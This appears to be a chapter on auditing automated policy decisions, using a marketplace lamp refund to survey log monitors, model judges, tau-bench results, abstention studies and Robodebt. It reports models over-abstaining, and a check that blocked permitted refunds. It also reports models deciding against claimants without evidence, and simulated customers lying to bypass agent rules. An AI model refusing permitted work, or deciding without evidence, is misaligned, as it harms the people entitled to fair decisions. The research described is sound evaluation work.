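Many procedures also restrict the order of events. Suppose the marketplace adds the rule "no refund before the photo is checked". When the case closes, the file contains both a refund and a photo check, and the conditions above would be true whichever came first.

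Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for such rules. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step of a log, such as `refund` and `photo_checked`, and joins them with "not", "and" and "or". It adds two basic operators. "Next p" means that p holds at the following step. "p until q" means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it. Other operators follow from these. "Eventually p" is "true until p", and "always p" is "not eventually not p".

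One might write the photo rule as "not refund until photo_checked". But "until" requires the photo check to happen at some point, so a late claim that the system refused without looking at the photo would violate the formula. The correct version allows for this case:

(¬refund U photo_checked) ∨ □¬refund

Here U is "until", □ is "always", ¬ is "not" and ∨ is "or". The formula requires that either no refund is made before a photo check or no refund is made at all.

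A program called a monitor can check the log against the formula one step at a time. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the log must still satisfy. While neither the photo check nor the refund has occurred, the formula stays the same and the verdict is "not yet settled". If the photo check comes first, the formula becomes "true" and the monitor reports that the log satisfies the rule. If the refund comes first, the formula becomes "false", and the step at which this happened is the evidence of the violation.

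A rule can be "not yet settled" without being undecidable. For example, a rule may require that every approved refund eventually be paid. An unfinished log can't violate this rule, however long the buyer has waited, because payment could still come later. An auditor of closed cases has to add a deadline, which the marketplace should have included in the rule.

Logs consist mostly of text and tool calls rather than propositions. TRAC, the method in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, therefore uses a language model to label the propositions that hold at each step and an ordinary program to apply the logic to those labels. The paper proves that if the labels are perfect, no continuation of the log could satisfy a rule that the monitor has reported as violated. For a refund, the model might label the line "image 1: crack visible in base" as `photo_checked`, and the monitor would then compare its position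 in the log with the payment's. The monitor could not do this for the lamp, because the marketplace kept no record of the steps between the photos and the notice.

The paper compares TRAC with model judges, which read the whole log and the rules in plain language. The logs came from agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked in a text game or ran simulated science experiments. Over 40 runs, TRAC with a small labelling model matched or beat the F1 scores of the largest judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they recognised the events but reasoned badly about their order. The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the reference answers came from TRAC's own monitor, run with perfect labels. A judge that followed the plain-language rule would lose marks wherever that rule differed slightly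 from its formula.

A second experiment is less open to this objection. The models read artificial logs of random events, such as a red oval next to a deer, and had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about ten steps apart, and fell to near chance at longer distances. The strongest models stayed accurate on this rule but declined similarly on a more complicated one. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules in one prompt rose from 1 to 20.

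The models had no tools in these tests. A model that could write and run code might do better, though it would then be translating the rule into a program. The distance between events is unlikely to matter much for a refund with a dozen logged steps, but a benefits case that runs for months under twenty rules is closer to the conditions in which the judges failed.

### Asking a model to read the whole case

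A model judge can use the policy as written, so the rules don't have to be translated into code or temporal logic. It receives the policy, the case file and the decision, and returns a verdict with reasons. It can also apply a phrase like "badly packed" to a photograph or a description of one, which neither code nor temporal logic can do.

In the lamp case, the auditor should ask about the refund and the charge separately, one rule at a time, and require the judge to cite evidence for each fact. The auditor should also allow "undecidable" as an answer, because a judge that has to choose between "complied" and "violated" can only guess about the charge and will still give reasons for its guess.

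*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) tested how well model judges apply a written policy. The judges read customer-service test cases and scored from 1 to 10 how well the behaviour each test expected of an agent complied with the policy. Scores dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the airline policy with a retail one, so the judges were using the policy and not just rewarding behaviour that sounded reasonable.

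A person also rated 50 of the cases. Koren and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of cases that both raters rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.32 to 0.67 across three judges and three questions. Ignoring ties, the judge and the person agreed on the order of roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of the pairs. They agreed most when counting the policy rules a customer's request would break. This much agreement is good enough for choosing which cases a person should read first, but probably not for deciding whether to return a seller's $60.

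### Test cases with known answers

Testing any of these methods requires cases whose correct outcome is known. Much of the research on customer-service agents takes these cases from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds such agents, launched in June 2024. Each task has a written policy, a database of customers and orders, and tools for reading and changing the database. A language model plays the customer. τ²-bench added a telecom company whose customers can also act, for example by changing a setting on their phone.

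Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added spoken conversations and a banking test. The bank's rules and procedures are spread over 698 documents, and the agent must find the relevant ones before applying them. A customer who disputes a card payment may need the agent to freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), who designed the banking test, grade the agent only on "policy-compliant state changes", meaning correct updates to the database, however persuasive its conversation. At release, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so applying the rules was evidently a bigger obstacle than finding them.

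Scores on the banking test have since doubled. In early December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The older telecom test no longer separates strong models, because two share the top score of 99.1% on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom*. On the airline test, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* on 20 November with 80.0%, half a point ahead of Qwen3.5 397B.

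Some failures result from flaws in the test. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. An agent could fail one of these tasks because it followed the policy. *SABER* (2025) also reports that annotation errors and underspecified tasks artificially limit the scores agents can reach, and Sierra included many corrections in its 2026 release. Checking the final database also does not reveal latent failures.

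### One record, many rules

Sometimes an organization wants to check past decisions against a new rule. Suppose the marketplace decides in December that no seller should pay for damage without a chance to reply, and wants to find every earlier case that broke this rule. A model judge would have to reread every log, and do so again for each new rule.

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes reading each log only once. A writer model, which sees no policy, turns the log into a ledger that lists every action in chronological order with its target, amount and outcome. The ledger is meant to be about 1,100 tokens long (tokens are mostly words or parts of words). Later, a reader model receives the ledger and one rule, but not the log, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

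The ledger for the lamp would record the time of the complaint, what each photo shows, the refund and the charge. The writer should describe any padding visible in the seller's photo without calling it adequate, because the reader might copy that opinion. For this reason, Nagarajan and colleagues instruct their writer to leave out all judgments.

They tested the method on 300 airline and retail logs from τ-bench and 300 telecom logs from τ²-bench. Most of the rules forbade a single action, such as cancelling a reservation. Each of these came in two wordings, one with the software's name for the action and one in plain language. The score is the probability that a log with a violation is rated more suspicious than a log without one, so 0.5 is chance. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote the ledgers, read them and, for comparison, reread the full logs. In a third approach, a script listed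 the tool calls for the reader.

| What the model read (τ-bench) | Rule with the software's term | Rule in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| Ledger | 0.938 | 0.920 |
| Script's list of tool calls | 0.963 | 0.932 |

Rewording a rule without changing its meaning lowered the score of the model that reread the logs, from 0.971 to 0.816 on the telecom logs. The ledger reader's score changed by less than 0.02 in both tests, perhaps because a ledger already describes actions in ordinary prose. Even a model with 31 billion parameters gave every log the lowest suspicion score when one rule was reworded. Auditors who use a model judge should try each rule in several wordings before they trust its verdicts.

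The script's list did best on single actions, but it had an advantage for half of the τ-bench logs because it included tool calls missing from the text the other methods used. It scored 0.496, no better than chance, on two rules that combined several facts. One rule covered changes to two or more orders, and the other covered charges or refunds totalling more than $100. On these rules, the larger model, reading the full log, beat the ledger reader by 0.080. A program written for each rule would be a better choice for counting orders and adding up amounts.

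Ledgers also use fewer tokens than rereading when there are at least two rules to check on τ-bench, or three on the telecom logs. Seven checks of a τ-bench case took about 13,500 tokens with a ledger, including writing it, and 29,700 by rereading.

However, any fact the writer leaves out of the ledger is missing from every later check. Both the customer and the agent could act in the telecom cases, but the ledgers often did not record which one did. This caused most of the false alarms on a rule about roaming. In the lamp example, the entry "seller charged $60" would not show whether the software or a member of staff made the charge. Attaching the full log to the ledger did not help, and on the reworded τ-bench rules it lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.789. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original logs and have a person read them before any serious decision.

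The experiment mostly tested whether a forbidden action had occurred, so it provides little evidence about rules like R1, which permit an action under conditions. A search for charges that conflict with the December rule can find cases to reopen, but these are not violations because the rule was not yet in force when the charges were made.

### Checks built into the decision

A check that runs before the payment can stop a wrong charge, so the seller never has to ask for the money back. In Policy-as-Skill, the design by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, each kind of decision has its own versioned package. The package sets out which policy passages the model may consult, what evidence it needs, when the case must go to a person and which fields the system must record. The researchers tested it on 600 tasks, in which the model answered policy questions, checked compliance, classified risks and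 looked for conflicts between rules. These are the results without the optional fixed rules:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the reference answer | 53.8% |
| Citations that pointed to a retrieved passage | 100% |
| Expected policy references that the system gave | 98.4% |
| Required audit fields present | 100% |

The system got nearly half its decisions wrong, though it scored almost perfectly on the other three measures. Those measures check that the cited passages exist, that they are the relevant ones and that no field is missing, but none compares the decision with what the cited passage requires. A plain keyword search in the same study also had perfect citations, but only 28.5% of its decisions were right.

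The charge for the lamp has the same defect. An auditor who checked only that every notice was complete would pass it, and would also have passed a notice that charged the courier.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues used a small model, which partly explains the low accuracy, and a single expert wrote the reference answers. A stronger model would probably decide more cases correctly. But the citation and completeness scores are already near their maximum, so an organisation that tracked only those would not notice the improvement or a later decline in accuracy.

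The optional fixed rules raised accuracy to 61.2% and changed 401 of the 600 decisions. They corrected 181, made 137 correct ones wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 83. Accuracy at detecting conflicts rose by 59.3 points to 100%, but the reference answer to all 150 conflict tasks was "needs review", so a program that escalates every conflict would get them all right. Accuracy at classifying risks fell by 23.3 points. Without the conflict tasks, the fixed rules lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Fixed logic seems well suited to a rule like R4 but badly suited to deciding how much padding a lamp needs.

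PolicyGuide, by Kang and colleagues, guides an agent through written procedures. A language model converts the policy into a flowchart in advance, and the researchers check the flowchart. Whenever the customer writes, a separate verifier model works through the flowchart from the last recorded position to the first unmet step and instructs the agent to complete that step. Ordinary code stores the position, so tracking it doesn't depend on the model's memory of the conversation. A fact about the case counts only if a tool result confirms it. The customer's word is enough only for the customer's own choices, such as agreeing to a fee.

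In a flowchart for the lamp, the refund would depend on the courier's tracking, the photo and the claim history. The charge would come later, after a step such as "cause of damage established". With no evidence of the cause, the verifier would stop there and prompt the agent to ask for a photo of the box. But R3 does not mention such a step, so whoever writes or approves the flowchart would have to see that the rule implies one.

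Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide with a GPT 5.4 agent. The table shows the share of tasks in which all four runs succeeded, next to the share of the policy's requirements that prescribe an order:

| Domain | Requirements with a fixed order | Agent alone | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 61.4% |

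The retail gain was not statistically significant. The telecom gain was by far the largest, as expected for tasks that depend so much on the order of steps. In a separate check of 160 telecom runs, the agent reached the right outcome by the right procedure in 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide and 17.5% without it. Giving the agent only the flowchart was much less useful. On a set of 40 retail tasks, it reduced the share that succeeded in all four runs from 57.5% to 35.0%. The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation, which matters much more for an $18 mug than for a disputed flight.

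The airline results also show why a built-in check should be tested both on changes the policy forbids and on changes it permits. ToolGuard, which checks an action only when the agent attempts it, raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9% in runs where the agent had to prevent a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% where the policy permitted the change. PolicyGuide improved both rates, to 97.9% and 58.7%. If a marketplace counted only the wrong refunds it prevented, a system that refused every refund would get the best score.

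PolicyGuide blocks only the first unauthorised change after each message from the customer, so if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. For payments, it would be safer to keep the block until the agent has completed the missing step. When simulated customers lied about their eligibility, 8.7% of attacks succeeded with PolicyGuide, compared with 20.0% without it.

TRAC also has a version that intervenes during a case. It samples several possible continuations and estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it generates new answers, reminds the model of the rule or switches to a more cautious model. At least one of these measures reduced violations for every model and environment tested in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*.

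A company with a built-in check still needs an audit. If its flowchart is based on a misreading of R3, every charge that follows from that misreading will pass the check, and the auditor will find the mistake only by comparing the flowchart with the policy.

### Which rules suit which method

The choice depends on what the rule requires someone to establish:

| Kind of rule | Example | Suitable method |
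|---|---|---|
| Times, amounts and counts | R1, R4 | Code, with "unknown" for missing data |
| A threshold plus the content of an image | R2 | Code for the amount; a model or a person for the photo |
| Order of events | No refund before the photo check | A temporal-logic monitor, with a model to label the steps |
| A vague term | "Badly packed" in R3 | A model judge for sorting cases; a person for the doubtful ones |
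| Ban on one action, adopted after the event | No cancellations | A script if the log records each tool call in full; otherwise a ledger |
| A long procedure with several branches | Telecom repairs | A flowchart with a separate verifier during the case; a monitor afterwards |

R5 requires a notice to name the rule "relied on", but none of these methods can establish from the notice which rule the system actually used. Code can confirm that the notice names a rule, and a model judge can assess whether that rule supports the decision.

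Most policies need several methods, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least effort. For the charge to the lamp's seller, code can establish that the seller paid and that R3 therefore allows the charge only if the packing was bad. Nobody needs to look at the photos before then. A model judge could sort a year of such charges by whether there is visible evidence of poor packing, and a person could start with the charges that lack it, including the one for the lamp.

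## When the evidence is enough to decide

A reviewer can sort a year of charges by visible signs of poor packing to decide where to look, but how much evidence a charge needs depends on the standard of proof. In most civil cases the standard is "more likely than not", or a probability above 0.5. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is clearly much higher, though judges usually decline to express it as a number. If the evidence falls short, the party with the burden of proof loses.

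Evidence is enough for a decision if it makes every required fact at least as probable as the standard specifies. The same file can therefore be enough for one decision but not for another. For example, the lamp's file is enough for the refund but not for the charge.

R2 requires the buyer to produce a photo. Under R3, anyone who wants to charge the seller has to prove that the packing was bad, and the seller doesn't have to prove that it was good. A marketplace that charges sellers whenever they fail to prove good packing has reversed the burden of proof, even if its standard of proof is unchanged.

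Some decisions depend on several facts. Suppose the marketplace refuses a claim as fraudulent only if the photo is old and the buyer knew it. If each fact has a probability of 0.7 and the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.49. The marketplace should specify whether its standard applies to each fact or to the whole finding.

### Deriving the standard from costs

A deployer can work out a standard from the costs of its mistakes. Suppose that wrongly refusing an honest claim costs 180, counting the buyer's money, the time spent on an appeal and the customer the marketplace may lose. Wrongly paying a false claim costs 60. Let p be the probability that the claim is false. Refusing then costs 180(1 − p) on average and paying costs 60p, so refusing is cheaper when

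180(1 − p) < 60p, or p > 180/(180 + 60) = 0.75.

The threshold probability of ineligibility for refusing a payment is the harm of a wrongful refusal divided by the combined harm of a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

This calculation also determines who bears the burden of proof. At a threshold of 0.75, the marketplace has to show that a claim is false. If the buyer instead had to show that the claim was more likely true than not, a claim with a 0.6 probability of being false would be refused, even though refusing it costs 72 on average and paying it costs 36.

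The system can also abstain and pass the case to a person. Suppose a review costs 15 and always reaches the right answer. Paying is then cheapest when p is below 15/60 = 0.25, and refusing is cheapest when p is above 1 − 15/180, or about 0.92. Cases in between should go to a person. The review raises the threshold for an automatic refusal from 0.75 to 0.92 because the system no longer has to choose between paying and refusing when both are risky. The engineer C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970.

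The threshold depends on whose costs go into it. If the marketplace counts only its own loss from a wrongful refusal, say 20 in lost business, the threshold drops to 20/80 = 0.25 and the marketplace will refuse many honest buyers. An auditor should ask for the cost figures as well as the threshold. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that when the system gives claims a 0.8 probability of being false, about 80% of them are false.

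### Relevance, confidence and correct citation

Evidence is relevant if it changes the probability of a fact, but relevant evidence can still fall far short of the standard. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from question answering. Someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the only document states that Ali lives in Paris. The document is relevant but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a second document, in which Ali takes a train from Paris to Marseille, is enough to show that the country is France.

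Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a forged invoice could count as sufficient context. An auditor who doesn't know the right answer can still judge sufficiency. In their tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 115 question-and-document pairs as sufficient or insufficient with 93% accuracy.

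A model's confidence is a poor substitute for checking whether the evidence is enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents, but on only 18.6% once it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52%. Many of the documents did not contain the answer, so simply having documents may have made the models more willing to answer. When the documents were insufficient, the larger models of that period often answered wrongly, though they were right in 35–62% of such cases, through background knowledge or a lucky guess. If a seller loses $60 because a model guessed that the packing was bad, the seller has good reason to object even if the guess was right.

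An accurate quotation can still be insufficient evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which two models propose quotations for or against a claim, code confirms that each quotation exists, and an auditing model judges what it establishes. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The evidence file contained a passage about an unrelated story from "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing models quoted it accurately as evidence against the claim, the auditing model agreed, and the system declared the claim refuted.

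### When a high probability is not enough

Suppose the marketplace's records show that 80% of broken lamps had been badly packed. With no other information, the probability that this seller packed the lamp badly is 0.8, which exceeds both the "more likely than not" standard and the 0.75 threshold. Many people would still think it wrong to charge the seller on that basis.

Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The probability that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is 0.501, yet it seems absurd that the organisers could sue every spectator and win. A Massachusetts court rejected a similar inference in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), where a driver forced off the road by a bus sued the only company licensed to run buses there. The court held that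 favourable odds did not prove whose bus it was.

One explanation is that evidence should be connected to the particular case. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that it should be causally linked to the fact in dispute. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) asked whether the evidence would have been different if the fact had been different. If the seller had packed the lamp well, the 80% figure would have been the same, but a photo of the opened box would probably have shown padding. They also argued that verdicts based on statistics alone weaken the incentive to behave well, since the verdict doesn't depend on what the person did. This argument works less well for lamps, because a seller who packs carefully has fewer broken lamps to pay for.

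On the other side, Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan (2019) defend a probabilistic standard of proof in *Legal Probabilism*. All evidence leaves some chance of error, and a witness who is right 70% of the time is a worse guide than an 80% base rate. Ignoring the base rate also costs money. At that rate, 800 of 1,000 broken $60 lamps would have been badly packed. Charging every seller would wrongly take $12,000 from the 200 who packed their lamps well, while charging none would leave others to pay the $48,000 that careless sellers owed.

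In practice the two sides disagree less than this suggests. John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it, roughly how much of the relevant evidence one has. The base rate gives a probability of 0.8 with very little weight, and one photo of the box could move it to 0.1 or 0.99. Asking for that photo takes almost no effort, so someone who cares only about expected costs should also ask before charging.

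Disagreement remains if the box is gone and nobody photographed it. Under R3, the seller pays because of something this seller did, and a statistic about other sellers is weak evidence of that.

A marketplace that wants to use the base rate anyway could openly adopt a rule that divides the cost of unexplained breakages among all sellers. It should also check where the 80% came from. If the software charged sellers by default in the past, and the records count each charge as bad packing, the figure partly reflects that default.

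### Removing or swapping the decisive evidence

An auditor can test whether a system's decisions depend on the evidence they need:

1. Use the policy to identify the items on which the decision should rest.
2. Remove them and run the case again several times.
3. As a control, remove the same number of unimportant items from the original file.
4. Compare how often the system still decides.

The control checks whether the system abstains merely because the file got shorter. The auditor can also swap an item for one that supports the opposite decision. For the lamp, the seller's photo could show thick padding in one version and a bare box in another. If the system charges the seller equally often in both, the packing evidence doesn't affect the charge.

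Swapping is most informative in close cases, where a small influence can change the result. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) selects requests that a model approves 25–75% of the time, then shows the model earlier cases marked "approve", marked "deny" or with no outcome. The facts stay the same, so any change in the model's decisions comes from the marks. A marketplace that shows its model past refunds could run the same test.

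Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, applied the removal test to models that investigate accidents and vehicle defects. A model requests items from a case file, then either names a cause and closes the case or leaves it open and names what is missing. In 23 cases, the full file had enough evidence to establish a cause. The table shows how often models closed these cases after the researchers had removed some of that evidence.

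| Model | Unimportant items removed | Decisive items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 93% | 87% |
| The same small model after training on when to close | 52% | 26% |

Gemini named the right cause in 84% of the main test cases, but it also named a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that official investigators had left undetermined. The trained model followed the evidence better but left many solvable cases undecided. The differences are uncertain because there were only 23 cases, and the remaining evidence may sometimes have been enough to decide.

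Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. Some agencies usually find a cause and others usually don't, so a rule based only on which agency had investigated scored 83.0%, averaged over the cases to close and those to leave open. Like charging a marketplace's sellers according to the base rate, this decides cases without using the evidence in their files.

In November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues reported a similar test on 300 fact-checking claims. They withheld the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims. A judge model with 9 billion parameters still decided 43 claims (14%), and one with 27 billion decided 21 (7%). The procedure with an auditing model decided 38 or 25, depending on the auditing model. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the reference answer, so the models may have used background knowledge or found something useful in the other passages.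 A decision that stands after the evidence is removed is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a fault.

### What is known about abstention

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested abstention with 250 questions on Colorado unemployment benefits law, which they wrote using the state's training materials. They withheld critical facts in 56% of the questions, and the correct answer to those was "inconclusive". The table shows the share answered correctly. The stricter instructions told the model to defer when critical facts were missing.

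| System | Complete cases, plain instructions | Complete cases, stricter instructions | Missing facts, plain instructions | Missing facts, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |

With plain instructions, these three systems and Google's NotebookLM averaged 15% on cases with missing facts. Stricter instructions helped, but GPT 5.2 then withheld decisions in many cases it could have decided.

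Afane and colleagues got better results by splitting the work among three model calls. The first lists the legal requirements, the second marks each as satisfied or unaddressed, and the third reviews the marks and can overturn them. The system decides only if no critical gap remains. With Sonnet 4.5, this method scored 89% on both kinds of case. But the researchers created the gaps by deleting facts from complete cases, and real files are more often ambiguous or contradictory.

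AI models find it especially difficult to judge whether to act when the evidence is contradictory. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one task that should be carried out and another version, with a single change, that should not. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, but when the evidence conflicted, the models averaged 28%. They were no more careful when an action would change records than when they only had to write a report. Sometimes they acted before noticing the problem, for example by cancelling a flight and only then finding that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

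More reasoning does not reliably make models abstain when they lack the information to answer. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked essential information, and models could notice that information was missing and still answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of this failure to reasoning training, because the same models without it had a smaller gap between answering and abstaining. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that read images and robot instructions. They abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object was missing but only 2.6% where the instruction could refer to several objects. Higher reasoning settings made GPT 5.4 abstain less.

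Abstaining too often is also a fault. In Pavlíček and colleagues' main test, when the evidence was present, the larger judge model was right on 156 claims and the smaller one on 186, mainly because the larger model abstained more often. One passage described the jail sentences of two unnamed men who had thrown bacon at a mosque. The smaller model, like the human annotators, accepted it as support for a claim that named the men, while the larger model abstained.

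The software around a model can cause needless abstentions too. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, examined 34 claims that had a definite answer but that their system had labelled "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those, and validation rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. An auditor who finds many abstentions should therefore check whether evidence was missing before asking customers for more.

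When models decide without enough evidence, they often decide against the claimant or the claim. Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of Afane and colleagues' cases with missing facts, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* that models reading a few abstracts too often called a claim refuted because they had found no support for it. In their own system, a separate judge scores from 0 to 1 whether the evidence is sufficient, and the system keeps searching until the score reaches 0.8 or it has completed four rounds.

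### Verification steps in seller appeals

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) addresses missing evidence in appeals by sellers sanctioned by an e-commerce platform. A first reviewer rejects an appeal, and a second may overturn the rejection, often after a check that the first never made. A model given only the first reviewer's file lacks the result of that check, but it can easily write that the supplier's documents "appear authentic".

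Their scheme, Evidence-Action-Factor-Decision, requires a verification step between the evidence and the conclusion:

| Layer | Seller appeal | Charge for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Purchase invoice | Seller's packing photo |
| Action | Compare the invoice with a supplier registry | Inspect the padding in the delivered box |
| Factor | Supplier relationship confirmed | Bad packing: unresolved |
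| Decision | Reinstate the seller | Ask for a photo of the box |

The system first extracts these four layers from past cases and records where the second reviewer disagreed with the first. For a new appeal, it retrieves similar cases, identifies which checks resolved the same objection before, and searches the file for evidence of each check. It requests more information when evidence of a critical check is missing, rather than when its confidence is low, and specifies what is missing.

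In the offline test, a model given only the case agreed with the second reviewers on 70.8% of appeals. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model also had the verification steps and could request information, and to 95.8% with the full system. These percentages match 17, 21 and 23 of 24 cases, so the last improvement is two cases. However, the paper describes 27 test cases, and its results for simpler retrieval methods fit that number. The scoring also gave credit for requesting information when the second reviewer had used tools the system lacked, and the basic model could not make such requests.

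The platform then ran the system alongside its reviewers on 136 live appeals. Du and colleagues report 97.1% agreement in one part of the paper and 96.3% in another, though agreement doesn't show that the reviewers were right. The system never approved an appeal that the reviewer had rejected, but by the paper's counts it rejected one that the reviewer had granted. That seller would have stayed blocked without being asked for more evidence.

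### Robodebt

Public agencies made the same mistakes before they had language models. Afane and colleagues recall that Michigan's unemployment system falsely accused over 20,000 people of fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme falsely accused far more people, using a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, calculated benefits each fortnight, and recipients reported their earnings for that period. The tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Staff had long compared the two to find possible overpayments, and often asked employers for payroll records before raising a debt. From 2016, an automated system divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings for each one.

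Suppose a student earned nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then earned A$2,000 in each of the next 13. The annual total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The student correctly reported no earnings while on benefits and owed nothing, but the system would treat A$1,000 as unreported in each of those fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the system would calculate a debt of A$350 for each one, or A$4,550 in all.

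The average was relevant evidence, and a mismatch with the reported earnings was a good reason to ask questions. But the average could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight unless their income was steady, and many people on benefits had casual or seasonal work.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Centrelink asked people in writing to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't reply or no longer had the records, the system used the average. The agency had legal powers to get payroll records from employers but largely left recipients to find the evidence themselves. By the removal test, the system was deciding without the decisive evidence. Many recipients also had to pay a 10% recovery fee, and the government used debt collectors and seized tax refunds.

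Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, began ruling that an average alone could not prove a debt. These rulings were unpublished. The department did not appeal against them and kept using averages in other cases.

Deanna Amato challenged an averaged debt of more than A$2,700 in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid. Centrelink recalculated it and found that she owed A$1.48. In 2020 the government announced that it would repay debts based on averaging. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of about A$751 million.

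A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

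## Photographs and video as evidence

The income averages in Robodebt came from genuine tax records but could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. A genuine photograph can fall short in the same way. Before a decision rests on an image, someone should have answered four questions about it:

1. Is it authentic, or did someone generate or alter it?
2. Does it show this item at the relevant time?
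3. Did the model read it correctly?
4. Does it bear on the fact in dispute?

| Question | Buyer's photo of the cracked base | Seller's photo of the packed lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic? | No sign of forgery, but nobody checked | The same |
| This item, at this time? | Probably this lamp; nothing dates the photo | Might be a different lamp |
| Read correctly? | Yes, if the line is a crack and not a seam or a shadow | Unknown, because the marketplace kept no description |
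| Bears on the dispute? | On the damage, but not on its cause | On the packing |

R2 requires a photo of the damage, and a generated picture of a crack would not meet that requirement. Nothing in the file suggests the photo was forged, so the refund can stand. The charge to the seller still fails on the fourth question.

Software that detects generated images helps only with judging whether a photo is authentic, not whether the claim it supports is honest. If a buyer smashes a lamp on purpose and photographs it, the photo is authentic but the claim is dishonest. Another buyer might use an AI tool to sharpen a blurred photo of a real crack, and a detector could flag that photo even though the lamp is broken.

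### Six thousand marketplace disputes

VerdictBench is a good test of the third and fourth questions. Sun and colleagues published this collection of 6,000 disputes with their CyberJurors system. The disputes come from a platform for second-hand goods, where 17 jurors vote on each case. Fourteen people who had served as jurors gave the researchers access to their past cases.

Each simulated juror in CyberJurors identifies the point in dispute, examines the evidence, compares the two sides and reaches a verdict. It examines each side's evidence separately, one piece at a time, and stops after three pieces or once it has enough. For the verdict, it also receives the platform's rules.

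The 17 simulated jurors then read each other's reasons and can vote again, for up to three rounds. They also receive guidelines that a language model drew from similar past cases.

In the second stage, the juror uses the text accompanying each item to decide which items to examine, so it may never open a decisive photo that its sender described badly. The final instructions ask the juror to consider whether either side fabricated evidence, but the system has no forgery detector and doesn't examine the files' metadata.

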